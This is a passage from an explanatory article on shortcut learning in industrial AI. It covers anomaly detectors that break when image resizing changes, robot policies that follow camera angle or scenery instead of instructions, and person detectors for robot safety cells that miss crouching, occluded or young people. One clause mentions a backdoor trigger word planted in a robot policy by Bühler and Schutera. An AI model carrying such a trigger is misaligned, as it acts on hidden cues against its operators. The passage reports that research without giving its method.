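Kauffmann and colleagues first shrank the images by nearest-neighbour resizing, which copies one original pixel for each pixel in the small image and discards the rest. MVTec AD images are 700 to 1,024 pixels wide, so the method kept about one pixel in 10 to 20, leaving jagged edges and speckle. For the second test, the team used a method with antialiasing, which blends neighbouring pixels and gives a smoother image. A routine software update could make the same change in a factory.

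The table shows F1 scores for D2Neighbors and for PatchCore, a stronger and widely used detector. The team added blur to some models to try to fix the failure. The column for flagging every image is calculated from the standard test sets.

| Category | Flag every image | D2Neighbors, old resizing | D2Neighbors, new resizing | D2Neighbors with blur, new resizing | PatchCore, old resizing | PatchCore, new resizing | PatchCore with blur, new resizing |
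|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Capsule | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| Pill | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Toothbrush | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.64 | 0.98 |
| Wood | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Average | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.96 |

D2Neighbors' average score fell from 0.92 to 0.80, with the largest drop on wood, where fine detail covers the whole image. Its stable score on pills is weak evidence of robustness, because a model that flagged every pill would score equally well.

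PatchCore fell from 0.92 to 0.85. It uses a neural network pretrained on other images to describe small patches of each photograph, then compares each patch with stored patches from good parts. The patch that differs most determines the score, so noise spread across the image can't add up as it does in D2Neighbors. PatchCore still dropped from 0.89 to 0.64 on toothbrushes. Kauffmann and colleagues suggest that antialiasing weakened the thin, bent bristles too much for the network to still detect them.

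### Blurring the images before inspection

The team fixed the problem by blurring every image before the model processed it, using a filter that averages over 11 by 11 pixels. They applied the blur during training as well as testing, so the stored images lost their noise too. With the new resizing, D2Neighbors reached 0.93 and PatchCore 0.96. The blur also improved both models' averages with the old resizing, to 0.94 and 0.97.

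This test favoured the repair, because blurring and antialiasing both remove fine detail. Once all the images have been blurred, it matters much less which method was used to resize them. The result doesn't show that blurring protects against other changes. For example, a darker image is still darker after blurring.

Blurring could also hide very small defects, which are already the hardest to find. In *Reproducing INP-Former*, Liang and Osorio Rivera (2026) tested a newer detector on MVTec AD. Of the 250 images with the smallest defects, only 63.6% scored above a threshold based on the scores of good parts.

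### Whether the data or the model was at fault

The fault may come from the data, which contained noise and irrelevant detail, or from the model's inductive bias, its built-in tendency to respond to some features more than others. Kauffmann and colleagues stress the inductive bias. D2Neighbors counts a difference at any pixel equally, and training on good parts alone gives it no information about which differences matter. Models that learn from labelled examples, by contrast, tend to filter out frequencies that don't help with the task.

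More data would not necessarily solve this. Kauffmann, Ruff and colleagues (2020), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection*, analysed a similar distance-based detector. When images have many pixels, the distances between them become nearly equal, and the detector's score is approximately

$$s(x) \approx \lVert x-\bar{x}\rVert^2 + \text{constant}$$

where the barred x is the average image of a good part. More training images make this average more precise, but the noise in a new image still adds to its score.

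The 2024 study's best evidence comes from changing how D2Neighbors adds up differences while using the same photographs. With absolute differences instead of squares, F1 fell from 0.93 to 0.74 when the image resizing changed. With fourth powers, it fell from 0.91 to 0.83. Higher powers give more weight to large differences, such as those at a defect, and less to faint noise. In the worked example, noise contributes ten times as much as the defect with absolute differences, but about 1% as much with fourth powers.

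The training data still contributed to the failure, because all the images in it had been resized the same way. The comparison doesn't include a D2Neighbors model trained on images resized by both methods, whose performance might have dropped less. Lowering the threshold might also have recovered some of the missed defects.

### Why the test set gave no warning

Engineers usually evaluate a model on a held-out test set, which they did not use in training. This can show whether the model has merely memorised its training images, but not whether it depends on something that the training and test images share. In MVTec AD, each category has one camera view and one lighting setup, and Kauffmann and colleagues initially resized all the images in the same way.

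In the worked example, a detector that measured only the defect and one that also counted the noise would both classify every test part correctly. Their results would differ only when the noise changed. A larger test set from the same source would estimate performance under the old conditions more precisely, but would give no information about the new ones. Cross-validation, which repeats the test with different divisions of the data, has the same limitation. False steel labels can go unnoticed for a similar reason if someone alters the training and test sets in the same way.

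### Newer tests with changed lighting and cameras

Several newer benchmarks deliberately vary the conditions. *The MVTec AD 2 Dataset* (Heckler-Kram, Neudeck and colleagues, 2025) introduced one with eight new inspection tasks and more than 8,000 images. According to MVTec, the test images include lighting that the training data may not cover.

Results on such benchmarks often use AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen defective part scores higher than a randomly chosen good one. Guessing gives 50%. Liang and Osorio Rivera's detector had an AUROC of 99.7% on MVTec AD and 63.4% on MVTec AD 2. Changed lighting explains little of this gap, because the detector reached only 68.2% under regular lighting, compared with 64.2% on underexposed images and 69.3% on overexposed ones. Most of the gap probably comes from harder products and defects. *SPARC* (2026) also warns about comparing scores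 across the two benchmarks.

Cao, Cheng and colleagues (2025) photographed 999 objects from 12 angles under 10 lighting settings for *Visual Anomaly Detection under Complex View-Illumination Interplay*. A detector with an AUROC of 99.6% on MVTec AD scored 81.3% on their images. The same caution applies to this comparison because the objects differed as well as the conditions.

Efe and Temizel (2026), in *Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies*, avoided this problem by altering copies of the same test images. Their detectors looked for missing, extra or wrongly combined parts. The researchers left some images unchanged, darkened others by 20% to 60% and shrank the scene in the rest by 5% to 15%. Four detectors that compare images with normal examples lost between 9.7 and 34.1 percentage points of AUROC. CSAD and SALAD, the best two on unaltered images,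 fell from 97.7% to 68.1% and from 96.4% to 62.3% respectively.

CSAD and SALAD failed for different reasons. CSAD became worse at telling good parts from bad ones even when all the images had the same alteration. SALAD lost less of this ability within each condition, but its scores shifted between conditions, so no single threshold worked for all of them. A factory could reduce SALAD's problem by setting a separate threshold for each lighting condition, but this would not restore most of CSAD's lost accuracy.

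The alterations also tended to raise the anomaly scores of good parts, which leads to false alarms, whereas the smoother resizing lowered D2Neighbors' scores and let defects through. Efe and Temizel's own model learned from good images and artificially created anomalies. Its performance fell only from 93.2% to 92.5%, although its training included neither darkening nor shrinking. But Pemula, Zhang and Dabeer (2025) warn in *Robust AD* that computer-made changes like these often fail to capture the complexity of real ones.

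Even when conditions don't change, AUROC can make a detector look more useful than it is. In *Beyond Academic Benchmarks*, Baitieva, Bouaouni and colleagues (2025) also measured how many good parts a detector passes when its threshold is set to miss only 2% of defective ones. On one dataset with more than 20 types of real production defects, PatchCore had an AUROC of 88.0% but passed only 16.5% of the good parts, so people would have to recheck the rest.

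### Explanation methods as a check

Before conditions change, heatmaps can reveal that a detector relies on background or noise. The 2020 study measured this as the detector's AUROC minus a score for how well its heatmap matched the outlined defect, both on a scale up to 100. One neural-network detector had an AUROC of 96.4 on toothbrushes but a heatmap score of only about 20, a difference of 76.0.

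A large difference is a reason to look at the heatmaps, but it doesn't prove that the detector will fail. For example, a detector that responds only to the edge of a large stain would match the outlined area poorly, even though it is responding to the stain. The comparison also requires defective examples with accurate outlines, which many factories lack.

Layer-wise relevance propagation needs rules suited to each type of model. Kauffmann and colleagues used it to explain D2Neighbors' scores, but they inferred PatchCore's sensitivity to fine detail from the drop in its performance after the resizing changed. An engineer who can't trace a model's calculations can run the same kind of test by resizing, blurring or darkening the test images and counting the defects the model then misses.

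## Robots that follow the camera angle instead of the instruction

Suppose researchers film every demonstration of one robot task from the left and every demonstration of another from the right. The model can then distinguish the tasks by camera angle, so training does little to teach it to follow the instruction. This link between angle and task can arise by accident, unlike the trigger word that Bühler and Schutera planted. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) trace such shortcuts to how researchers assemble large robot datasets.

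### How shared datasets tie tasks to scenery

Recording demonstrations is laborious, so developers often pool recordings from many laboratories. *Open X-Embodiment* (2023) describes a pool of more than a million recordings from 22 types of robot. Its creators combined 60 existing datasets from 34 laboratories, according to the project's website. Many of these datasets show one type of robot doing a few tasks in a few scenes.

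Xing and colleagues examined 27 of the collections, which developers had used to train several well-known robot models. Most had fewer than ten tasks. Only 165 of the 182,158 tasks appeared in more than one collection, and only 3.7% of the pairs of collections shared a task. The true overlap may be higher, because laboratories can describe the same action in different words.

The team also compared the first camera image of each episode. Images within a collection were far more alike than those in ordinary photo datasets, and images from different collections formed clusters with little overlap. A model could therefore often identify the collection from the image and so rule out most tasks.

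Scenery can also reveal the task within a single dataset. In one from Berkeley, people's activity changed the background when the task changed. In another, Language Table, the lighting changed occasionally but independently of the task, so it could not be used to identify the task.

### A can instead of a spoon

Xing and colleagues tested three models trained on Open X-Embodiment in SIMPLER, a simulator that imitates the settings of two of that dataset's collections. The models were told to put a spoon on a towel, a task from one collection, but all three consistently went to pick up a Coke can, a task found only in the other. The test shows that the models ignored the instruction, but it does not show whether they relied on the background, the camera angle or something else. Xing and colleagues acknowledge that they did not identify the specific shortcuts models learn from the full dataset.

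In an experiment on a real PIPER arm, the researchers paired each task with one camera angle. They recorded 20 demonstrations of putting a tissue bag on a plate, all from a left-hand camera, and 20 of putting a snack bag on a plate, all from a right-hand camera. Both bags were on the table every time. They fine-tuned π0 ("pi-zero"), the predecessor of π0.5, on the 40 demonstrations, then tested it with the pairings swapped, running 10 trials for each combination. When the instruction named the snack bag but the image came from the left-hand camera, the robot went for the tissue bag.

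The robot did not make this mistake every time. Evaluators watched videos of the trials and gave each a shortcut score of 1 if the robot clearly did the task associated with the camera view, 0.5 if its behaviour was ambiguous, and 0 if it attempted the right task. In a similar experiment, π0 had an average shortcut score of 0.6 and completed the requested task in 20% of trials.

### A formula for two separate collections

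To measure how closely scenery and task go together, Xing and colleagues use normalised mutual information. It is 0 if the two are unrelated and 1 if each completely determines the other. The measure depends on entropy, which describes how varied something is. For values with probabilities p, the entropy in bits is

$$H = -\sum p \log_2 p$$

A single fixed value has an entropy of 0 bits, two equally likely values have 1 bit, and sixteen have 4 bits. If u is the task and v is the camera position, the normalised mutual information is

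$$\bar{I}(u,v) = \frac{2\,I(u,v)}{H(u)+H(v)}$$

where I is the number of bits that the camera position reveals about the task.

The formula for two collections rests on three assumptions:

- Each collection supplies half of the data.
- The collections have no tasks or camera positions in common.
- Within each collection, tasks and camera positions vary independently.

Any camera position then identifies the collection. This is a choice between two equally likely options, so it is worth 1 bit, and the position reveals nothing else about the task. The entropy of the tasks in the combined data is the average of the two collections' entropies, plus 1 bit for the choice of collection. The same is true of the camera positions. Substituting these values gives

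$$\bar{I}(u,v) = \frac{4}{C+4}, \qquad C = H(u_1)+H(u_2)+H(v_1)+H(v_2)$$

where C is the sum of the entropies within the two collections.

| Tasks and camera positions in each collection | Entropy of each factor | C | Normalised mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of each | 0 bits | 0 | 1.0 |
| 2 of each, equally likely | 1 bit | 4 | 0.5 |
| 16 of each, equally likely | 4 bits | 16 | 0.2 |

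The camera position determines the task when each collection contains only one task. If each contains 16, the camera position only narrows the possible tasks from 32 to 16, and the model needs the instruction to choose among them.

The camera position still reveals 1 bit in all three cases, and only its share of the total variety falls. The score can fall while the shortcut remains perfectly reliable. If each collection has one task but sixteen camera positions, C is 8 and the score is 0.33, yet every position belongs to only one task. Such a shortcut may be harder to learn, because the model must link 32 positions to two tasks, but the formula doesn't measure that difficulty.

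Xing and colleagues also give an upper limit on the link between task and camera position when collections overlap, which falls to zero if the collections share all their tasks and camera positions. This result doesn't hold if the collections use them in different proportions. Suppose task A and the left camera each appear in 90% of one collection's recordings and 10% of the other's. The limit would be zero, but 82% of the left-camera recordings in the combined data show task A. Sharing camera positions therefore works best if every collection uses them in similar proportions.

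### Testing the prediction in simulation

Xing and colleagues tested these ideas in LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated robot tasks. In each of the ten tasks, a robot arm had to put a bowl on a red plate. The tasks differed in where the bowl started and in the matching instruction. The team built two collections of up to five tasks each and gave each collection its own range of camera angles. Each task had 200 demonstrations, made by rendering 50 original movements from four random angles each. The tests paired tasks from one collection with camera angles from the other.

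The team varied the range of camera angles within each collection, the distance between the two ranges, and the number and layout of the bowl positions. They tested π0, a smaller VLA called MiniVLA, and Diffusion Policy. More variety within the collections, or a smaller gap between them, made all three models rely less on the shortcut and raised their success rates from zero. Extra bowl positions didn't help Diffusion Policy, however, probably because it receives no instruction to follow instead.

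The models stopped following the camera angle before they began to succeed at the right task. These experiments show the direction of the effect better than its size, because the team chose camera angles near the point where each model's behaviour changed and used different settings for different models.

More variety can also reduce performance. When the team increased the number of camera angles from 2 to 10 but gave each task its own angle, MiniVLA's success in the swapped tests fell to zero because task and camera no longer varied independently. A factory could make the same mistake by installing a new camera for each new job.

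### Connecting the collections

Xing and colleagues tried several ways to repair the training data. In one, they added demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both cameras. In another, they used an image-generation model to create the opposite camera's view of every image. In a separate experiment with a banana and a watermelon, they cut objects out of images and pasted them into each other's scenes.

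| Change to the training data | Tested on | Shortcut score before | Shortcut score after | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third object filmed from both cameras | Real arm | 0.6 | 0 | 20% | 75% |
| Generated views from the other camera | Real arm | 0.6 | 0.15 | 20% | 55% |
| Objects swapped between scenes | Real arm | 0.8 | 0.25 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Objects swapped between scenes | SIMPLER | 1.0 | 0.68 | Not reported | Not reported |

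The result for the third object is the most interesting, because the new demonstrations never showed the tissue bag from the right or the snack bag from the left. They only showed that the camera position doesn't determine the task. But they also enlarged the dataset, and the experiment had no control with the same number of extra demonstrations in the original pairings. With about 20 swapped trials per model, the difference between 75% and 55% could be due to chance.

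Demonstrations that connect collections also help when the robots differ. Yang, Finn and Sadigh (2026) found in *Data Analogies Enable Efficient Cross-Embodiment Transfer* that varied recordings worked well for new camera angles and backgrounds. For new arms and grippers, adding variety alone raised success only from 42% to 44% in simulation. Having two robots perform the same task with similar movements helped much more. On real robots, a mixture that included such matched demonstrations improved success by an average of 22.5% over large datasets without them.

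### Varying the camera and the background

Later experiments support recording training data from varied camera views but show that the mixture of views matters. Tang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Moving Eye*, used a second robot arm to carry the camera while an SO-101 arm, the type used in Bühler and Schutera's experiment, picked up objects. A model trained with one fixed camera succeeded in 85% of trials from the same view and 43% when the camera moved. A model trained on a mixture of moving and stationary views succeeded in 83% of trials with a moving camera.

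Training only on footage from a moving camera gave a success rate of 54.8% at putting pens in a holder, compared with 80.5% for training on many different stationary views. The best mixture, three parts stationary footage to one part moving, reached 89.0%. Tang and colleagues suggest that constantly changing images make the task harder to learn.

Varying the camera views did not stop the robot from using another shortcut, relying on the pen holder's usual position. When the holder stayed in one position throughout each group of recordings, the trained robot succeeded in 95.0% of trials with the holder in its usual place, but in 71.9% after the team moved the holder by its own width. A model trained with varied camera views and holder positions still succeeded in 90.6% of trials after the move.

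*Multi-Camera View Scaling for Data-Efficient Robot Imitation Learning* (2026) proposes reducing the cost by filming each demonstration with several cameras at once. In *Augmentron*, Tandon, Doriwala and colleagues (2026) instead altered existing recordings, replacing the background or table surface while keeping the robot, the objects and the movements. They fine-tuned π0.5 on three tasks, including folding a towel, and ran 150 real trials for each entry in the results table.

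| Test conditions | Real recordings only | Half real, half altered | All real, plus two altered sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 66.7% | 76.7% | 68.0% |
| Unfamiliar objects nearby | 18.0% | 45.3% | 50.7% |
| Steel surface instead of wood | 50.7% | 67.3% | 58.7% |

Replacing half of the real recordings with altered ones improved success in every condition, although the total amount of data stayed the same. A larger share of altered recordings didn't always help, but this comparison is less reliable because the amount of data and the training schedule also differed. The tests measured sensitivity to scenery in general and did not check whether the robot did a different task from the one requested.

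*OXE-AugE* (2025) describes a much larger dataset of altered recordings. It contains over 4.4 million, made by replacing the robots in 16 Open X-Embodiment collections with images of up to nine other robots. This weakens the link between a robot's appearance and its task, but it would not by itself remove a link between the background and the task, since the background stays the same.

### The same data, different shortcuts

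Xing and colleagues studied the data and left the design of the models to future work. In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) repeated the LIBERO camera test with several models and one task per camera position. When the camera angles differed most, π0 went for the wrong bowl position in 99% of the swapped tests and π0.5 in 100%. SmolVLA never did, although it had learned from the same demonstrations, but it completed only 10% of the swapped tests, compared with 62% of the familiar ones.

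The π0.5 result also suggests that good earlier training offers only limited protection. According to Xing and colleagues, the model's developers largely avoided Open X-Embodiment and used carefully controlled datasets instead. Fine-tuning on two tasks with different camera angles still created the shortcut.

To remedy this, Gerigk and colleagues use task scrubbing. An extra classifier learns to identify the task from the model's image features, while training adjusts those features to make the classifier fail. This makes the task harder to infer from the image features, so the instruction becomes more useful. For π0, task scrubbing reduced use of the shortcut from 99% to 0% and raised success in the swapped tests from 0% to 48%, with almost no loss on familiar combinations.

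The method was less dependable for π0.5. In one of three training runs, the model still took the shortcut about 90% of the time, and average success on familiar combinations fell from 66% to 45%. The team also used results from swapped tests to choose how strongly to apply the method, so a factory would need to run such tests during setup.

A robot can follow the instruction without looking for the object. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) kept a simulated scene unchanged but asked for a different object in it. SmolVLA and two other models went to the location from the scene's original task. π0, and usually π0.5, used the instruction to recall where the requested object had been during training and went there, even though the object was now somewhere else. SmolVLA's failure shows that a model can avoid one shortcut, such as relying on the camera angle, and still use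 another.

π0.5 did have some information about where the object was. Zhang and colleagues blocked the direct connection between the instruction and the movement, so that the instruction could affect the movement only through the image. The robot then reached the moved object in 64 of 200 trials, up from 29. A method that weakens the direct connection and strengthens the one through the image raised success on a set of such tasks from 16.6% to 40.8%.

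### Testing without the instruction

As with the inspection model, tests that match the training data can miss these shortcuts. A simple check is to remove the instruction. In *LangForce* (2026), a model that received only images succeeded in 44.6% of trials across 24 simulated tasks, close to the 47.8% for a model that also received instructions.

Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, found that when given no instruction, π0.5 still succeeded in 51.7% of standard LIBERO trials and a version of OpenVLA in 69.1%. On the group of tasks that share one scene, both fell to about 10%, because the image no longer showed which task to do.

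A stricter test is to request a new task in a familiar scene. In this test, π0.5 completed the new task in 13.2% of trials and the scene's old task in 60.9%. Fang and colleagues reduced the problem by calculating the robot's movement with and without the instruction and exaggerating the difference. The best version raised success on the new tasks to 21.7%, but the robot still completed the old task in 36.2% of trials.

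## Cameras that must detect every worker

Dataset bias can also affect the systems that protect people from robots. If a model's training images mostly show people standing in ordinary clothes, the model may not detect a worker in a protective suit crouching behind a pallet. If that model controls the robot's speed, the robot may keep moving towards the worker at full speed.

### How distance controls the robot's speed

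In speed and separation monitoring, a robot slows down as a person approaches and stops before the person is close enough to be hit. *Vision-Based Safety System for Barrierless Human-Robot Collaboration* (Amaya-Mejía, Duque-Suárez and colleagues, 2022) describes a cell that worked this way without fences. A depth camera 3.45 metres above the floor pointed down at a small cobot, a collaborative robot designed to share its workspace with people. A neural network detected people's heads, and software calculated each person's distance from the robot's base. The robot ran at full speed if everyone was more than 1,550 mm away, slowed to half speed if the nearest person was between 800 and 1,550 mm away, and stopped if anyone came closer.

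The 800 mm limit is the distance that the person and the robot could cover between them before the robot comes to rest:

$$S = (v_h+v_r)\,T_r + \big(v_h+\tfrac{1}{2}v_r\big)\,T_s$$

Here v_h is the person's walking speed (1,600 mm per second, from an international standard) and v_r is the robot's speed (500 mm per second). T_r is the system's reaction time (0.0283 seconds) and T_s is the robot's stopping time (0.4 seconds). The result is 799 mm. In tests with two people in view, the system took 0.0535 seconds to react on average, which would raise the distance to about 850 mm. But the robot stopped in less than 0.08 seconds on average, much faster than the 0.4 seconds used in the formula, so the cell still had a margin.

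The formula assumes that the system detects the person. If it never does, no distance is large enough. Every extra tenth of a second before the system reacts adds 210 mm to the required distance, whether the cause is slow computing, a late image or a missed detection.

The false negative rate is the most important measure here because a person the camera misses may be injured, whereas a false alarm stops the robot unnecessarily and wastes some production time. False alarms still matter, because a robot that keeps stopping loses the advantage of working without a fence.

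### Light curtains and laser scanners

A light curtain is a row of light beams across an opening, and the machine stops when anything blocks a beam. A safety-rated laser scanner sweeps a beam across an area and measures the distance to whatever reflects it. Neither device has to recognise a person. A worker in a fire suit blocks a beam just as a worker in a T-shirt does, provided the beam is at the right height. Both devices also check themselves for faults and stop the machine if they find one.

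Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues argue in *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments* that fences, light barriers and low robot speeds restrict production too much. Light barriers can't distinguish a worker from a vehicle delivering parts, so they stop the robot for both. The team, at the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS, is developing a camera system that stops a robot arm for people but not for automated vehicles. This creates a new danger, because the arm would keep moving if the system mistook a person for a vehicle.

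### What 91.5% recall means

Amaya-Mejía and colleagues tested their system on one 900-frame video of people walking around the cell. They marked every head by hand and compared the marks with the system's output. When a person was in the zone nearest the robot, the system detected them and assigned them to that zone 91.5% of the time (its recall).

Recall was 81.9% in the middle zone and 57.4% in the outer one, where the camera had no depth readings near the edges of the image. Most errors were missed detections, not people assigned to the wrong zone. The paper's conclusion gives the nearest zone's accuracy (97.9%) and precision (99.5%) but not its recall. Accuracy also includes correct reports that the zone is empty, and precision doesn't count missed people.

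With a recall of 91.5%, the robot may still stop for more than 91.5% of the people who approach it, because a single detection can be enough to stop it and a tracking program estimates where a person is when the detector briefly loses them. If errors in different frames were independent, the probability that the detector would miss a person in three consecutive frames would be 0.085³, or about 0.06%.

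Consecutive frames show almost the same scene, so if the detector misses a person who is bending over, it will probably miss them in the next frame too. If someone was in the nearest zone for 300 frames, filmed at 30 frames per second, a recall of 91.5% would leave about 25 missed frames. These could be 25 isolated gaps that the tracker could bridge, or one gap of 0.8 seconds, in which a person could walk 1.3 metres. One short video contains too few separate instances of people approaching to show which is more likely.

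Süme, Ponomarjova and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing human–robot collaboration with thermal images and deep neural networks*, report a higher score from a thermal camera 10 metres away from two cobots and the people around them. Their best model reached a mean average precision of 99.4% at the usual overlap threshold of 0.5. But the images showed only ten participants, and the team took one frame per second and split the frames at random between training and validation. The model had therefore probably learned from images of the same people taken seconds before the validation frames. Süme and colleagues do not yet consider the detection of people good enough for safety.

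### Which pedestrians detectors miss

Most large studies of which people cameras fail to detect use street photographs and concern driverless cars. Their results may not carry over to factories, where cameras often look down from the ceiling and people wear work clothes. The studies are more useful as a guide to what a factory should test.

Li, Sarro and colleagues (2023), in *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street*, tested eight pedestrian detectors on four sets of street images. The detectors missed 46.6% of children and 26.9% of adults on average. They also missed 38.6% of dark-skinned pedestrians and 31.1% of light-skinned ones.

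A later version of the paper, retitled *Bias Behind the Wheel*, still found an age gap, with detectors missing 43.9% of children and 23.8% of adults. The average skin-tone gap fell to less than half a percentage point. Both versions found that detectors missed more women than men at night.

In the first version, almost all of the average skin-tone gap came from two detectors, YOLOX and RetinaNet, which both missed 38.78% of dark-skinned pedestrians. The average gap for the other six was only about 0.2 percentage points. In the later version, YOLOX and RetinaNet missed between 2% and 5% of dark-skinned pedestrians at each of three levels of image contrast. Two different detectors are unlikely to have identical miss rates, so the original figures may have come from a fault in the test.

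The age gap is better supported. It hardly changed when Li and colleagues repeated the test with fewer adults, so the small share of children in the test images did not cause it. The better detectors also had this gap. Faster R-CNN, for example, missed about 5% of adults and 26% of children.

Li and colleagues suggest that size is the cause, because children take up fewer pixels and missed pedestrians also tend to be small in the image. If so, short adults, crouching workers and people far from the camera could be at greater risk too. The study did not test these cases separately.

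### Skin tone, posture and hidden bodies

Researchers at Sony AI developed the FHIBE benchmark to help find the causes of such differences. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) describes its 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas. The participants consented to this use and reported their own age, ancestry and skin tone. The dataset also records posture, lighting, camera distance and which parts of the body are visible.

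Person detectors were more accurate for people with darker skin on the FHIBE benchmark but for people with lighter skin on another benchmark, FACET. Xiang and colleagues found that errors were also more common when people were lying down, hugging another person or partly hidden. In images where most of the body was visible, one widely used detector showed no statistically significant difference by skin tone. This suggests that hidden body parts explain much of the gap, although a real difference would also be harder to detect in this smaller set of images.

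A good result on FHIBE isn't enough to certify a factory camera. Its participants are mostly close to the camera and near the centre of the image, which probably makes them easier to detect than a worker half hidden behind a machine.

Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of hidden body parts more directly in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*. They tested eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians photographed in 31 European cities, with labels showing which of 17 body points were hidden. For each body region, the table shows the average increase in the share of people missed when a point there was hidden.

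| Hidden region | Increase in people missed |
|---|---|
| Hips, knees or ankles | 21.1 percentage points |
| Shoulders, elbows or wrists | 12.2 percentage points |
| Eyes, ears or nose | 4.7 percentage points |

A bench, conveyor or pallet hides the lower body of a worker behind it in much the same way. The comparison doesn't prove that hidden legs alone caused the misses, since these pedestrians may have differed in other ways, but the pattern remained when Khoshkdahan and colleagues looked only at people who appeared large in the image.

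The detectors' miss rate also varied with posture. It was 6.8 points higher for people with straight legs held close together, as when standing still, than for people whose legs were apart or bent. It was 4.9 points higher for people with straight arms than for people with a bent elbow. Straight arms were three times as common in the images, so being common in a dataset doesn't guarantee that a group is easy to detect.

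The detector's settings can matter even more. A detector gives each possible person a confidence score, and engineers set the minimum score that counts as a detection. Raising this threshold from 0 to 0.75 increased the share of people missed from 1.2% to 10.8% for the best detector and from 7.2% to 60.6% for another. A higher threshold usually reduces false alarms, so a factory that raises it to avoid unnecessary stops may miss more people.

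### Protective clothing

High-visibility clothing can make people harder for a machine to detect. The US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety reported this problem in *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025). According to Autobody News' *Pedestrian Safety Gear Fails to Aid Automated Crash Prevention*, the test used an adult-sized dummy in several outfits, including reflective strips like those on roadworkers' clothing. Some cars' braking systems failed to detect the dummy in reflective clothing. AASHTO Journal's *AAA* describes night tests by the American motoring organisation AAA, in which the effects of high-visibility clothing ranged from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection.

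These tests show that a factory shouldn't assume a reflective vest helps a camera detect the worker wearing it. But they involved cars and darkness, so they don't measure how often a ceiling camera in a lit factory would miss someone in a vest.

Training images of protective clothing are also scarce. For *SH17*, Ahmad and Rahimi (2024) collected stock photographs of manufacturing and other work to train models that check for safety equipment. The collection has labels for 13,802 people but only 927 helmets, 530 safety vests and 530 safety suits, and some of these items aren't being worn. They argue that using photographs from around the world minimises regional and racial bias, but wide coverage alone doesn't show that a model detects every group equally well.

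There is little direct evidence on helmets. In *Real-time Robotics Situation Awareness for Accident Prevention in Industry* (2024), a robot that checked for helmets and vests did better with a man than with a woman. The researchers suggest that her long hair made the helmet harder to detect. The test included only two people, so it can't separate the effect of hair from other differences between them. It also measured how well the robot detected equipment, not people.

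### The Fraunhofer approach

Kurzidem and colleagues first list the conditions in which their system must work, including lighting, walking speeds, body measurements and objects that could hide someone. They then collect images, test the detector, look for patterns in its errors and repeat the process. Three ceiling cameras view the robot from different angles, so one may detect a person another misses.

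The team deliberately included difficult cases in its test set, such as partly hidden people and people whose clothing covered them completely. The detector missed 1,897 of 7,532 labelled people, or 25.2%. This shows that common detectors can perform badly in situations that occur in factories, such as when a worker bends down to tie a shoe or carries a large box. It is not an estimate of how many people the detector would miss on an ordinary working day.

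Kurzidem and colleagues set a target of fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, or 10⁻⁵ per hour. To meet it, they considered combining several frames, so that the system misses a person only if it misses them in every frame. If the errors were independent, nine frames would be enough:

$$0.2518^9 \approx 0.000004 < 10^{-5}$$

The team stresses that this works only if the errors are independent rather than systematic. If the detector never recognises a certain fire suit, it will miss anyone wearing it in all nine frames.

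The calculation also compares a probability for nine frames with a limit per hour. If the system had one set of nine frames to detect each person, 100 approaches an hour would give about 0.0004 expected misses per hour, 40 times the limit, even with independent errors. At 30 frames per second, waiting for nine frames could also delay the reaction by up to 0.3 seconds, which would add about 630 mm to the separation distance in the 2022 cell.

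Adding a different kind of detector could help more than adding frames. Kurzidem and colleagues add conventional motion detection, which uses no learned model and can react to a moving person regardless of clothing. It may still miss someone who keeps still. Vehicles also move, so engineers must decide whether the robot should stop when the motion detector reports movement but the learned model reports only a vehicle.

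Fraunhofer IKS's *PROTECT* describes a prototype that combines these methods with three speed zones. Researchers presented it to manufacturers and certification experts at the end of 2025, but it is still unclear how to certify such a system. Kurzidem and colleagues found no industrial standard for showing that a learned safety function is safe, so they borrowed a development process from the car industry. European law also places duties on the makers of safety components.

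### How a 99% average can hide a group at risk

Suppose a camera system detects 99% of workers who approach a robot. If it detects only 90% of approaches by one tenth of the workforce, it must detect every approach by everyone else:

$$0.9 \times 100\% + 0.1 \times 90\% = 99\%$$

Of 1,000 approaches spread evenly over the workforce, the system misses ten, all by workers in the smaller group. This group might be the maintenance staff, who crouch beside machines and wear different clothing. In a shift with 20 approaches to the robot, the system would miss a maintenance worker twice on average.

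A small general test would probably not reveal this. Thirty approaches by randomly chosen workers would have a 74% chance of producing no misses, compared with about 4% for 30 approaches by the affected group alone. These figures assume that the approaches are independent, so 30 frames of one person walking past the camera would provide much less information than 30 separate approaches.

Even a large benchmark can have too few images of a subgroup to reveal a detector's misses. FHIBE has 1,234 combinations of age group, pronoun, ancestry and skin tone, with a median of nine images each. If a detector found 90% of the people in one such combination, it would have a 39% chance of missing no one in nine independent images. Xiang and colleagues therefore compared only groups with at least ten people when looking for the largest differences.

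A factory can stage its own tests with the clothing, postures and obstacles found in its cells. To show with 95% confidence that the system misses fewer than 1% of approaches by workers in a particular suit, the factory would need about 300 independent approaches without a miss. That is practical for a few important groups but not for every combination of suit, posture and obstacle. Three hundred approaches are also far too few to show that the system has at most one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours.

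## Falsified motion data and real attacks on factories

False data injection works on both conventionally programmed robots and robots that learn. An attacker who alters the data passing between the controller, the joints and the operators' screens can change what the arm does, what the operators see, or both.

### How a screen can show a movement that didn't happen

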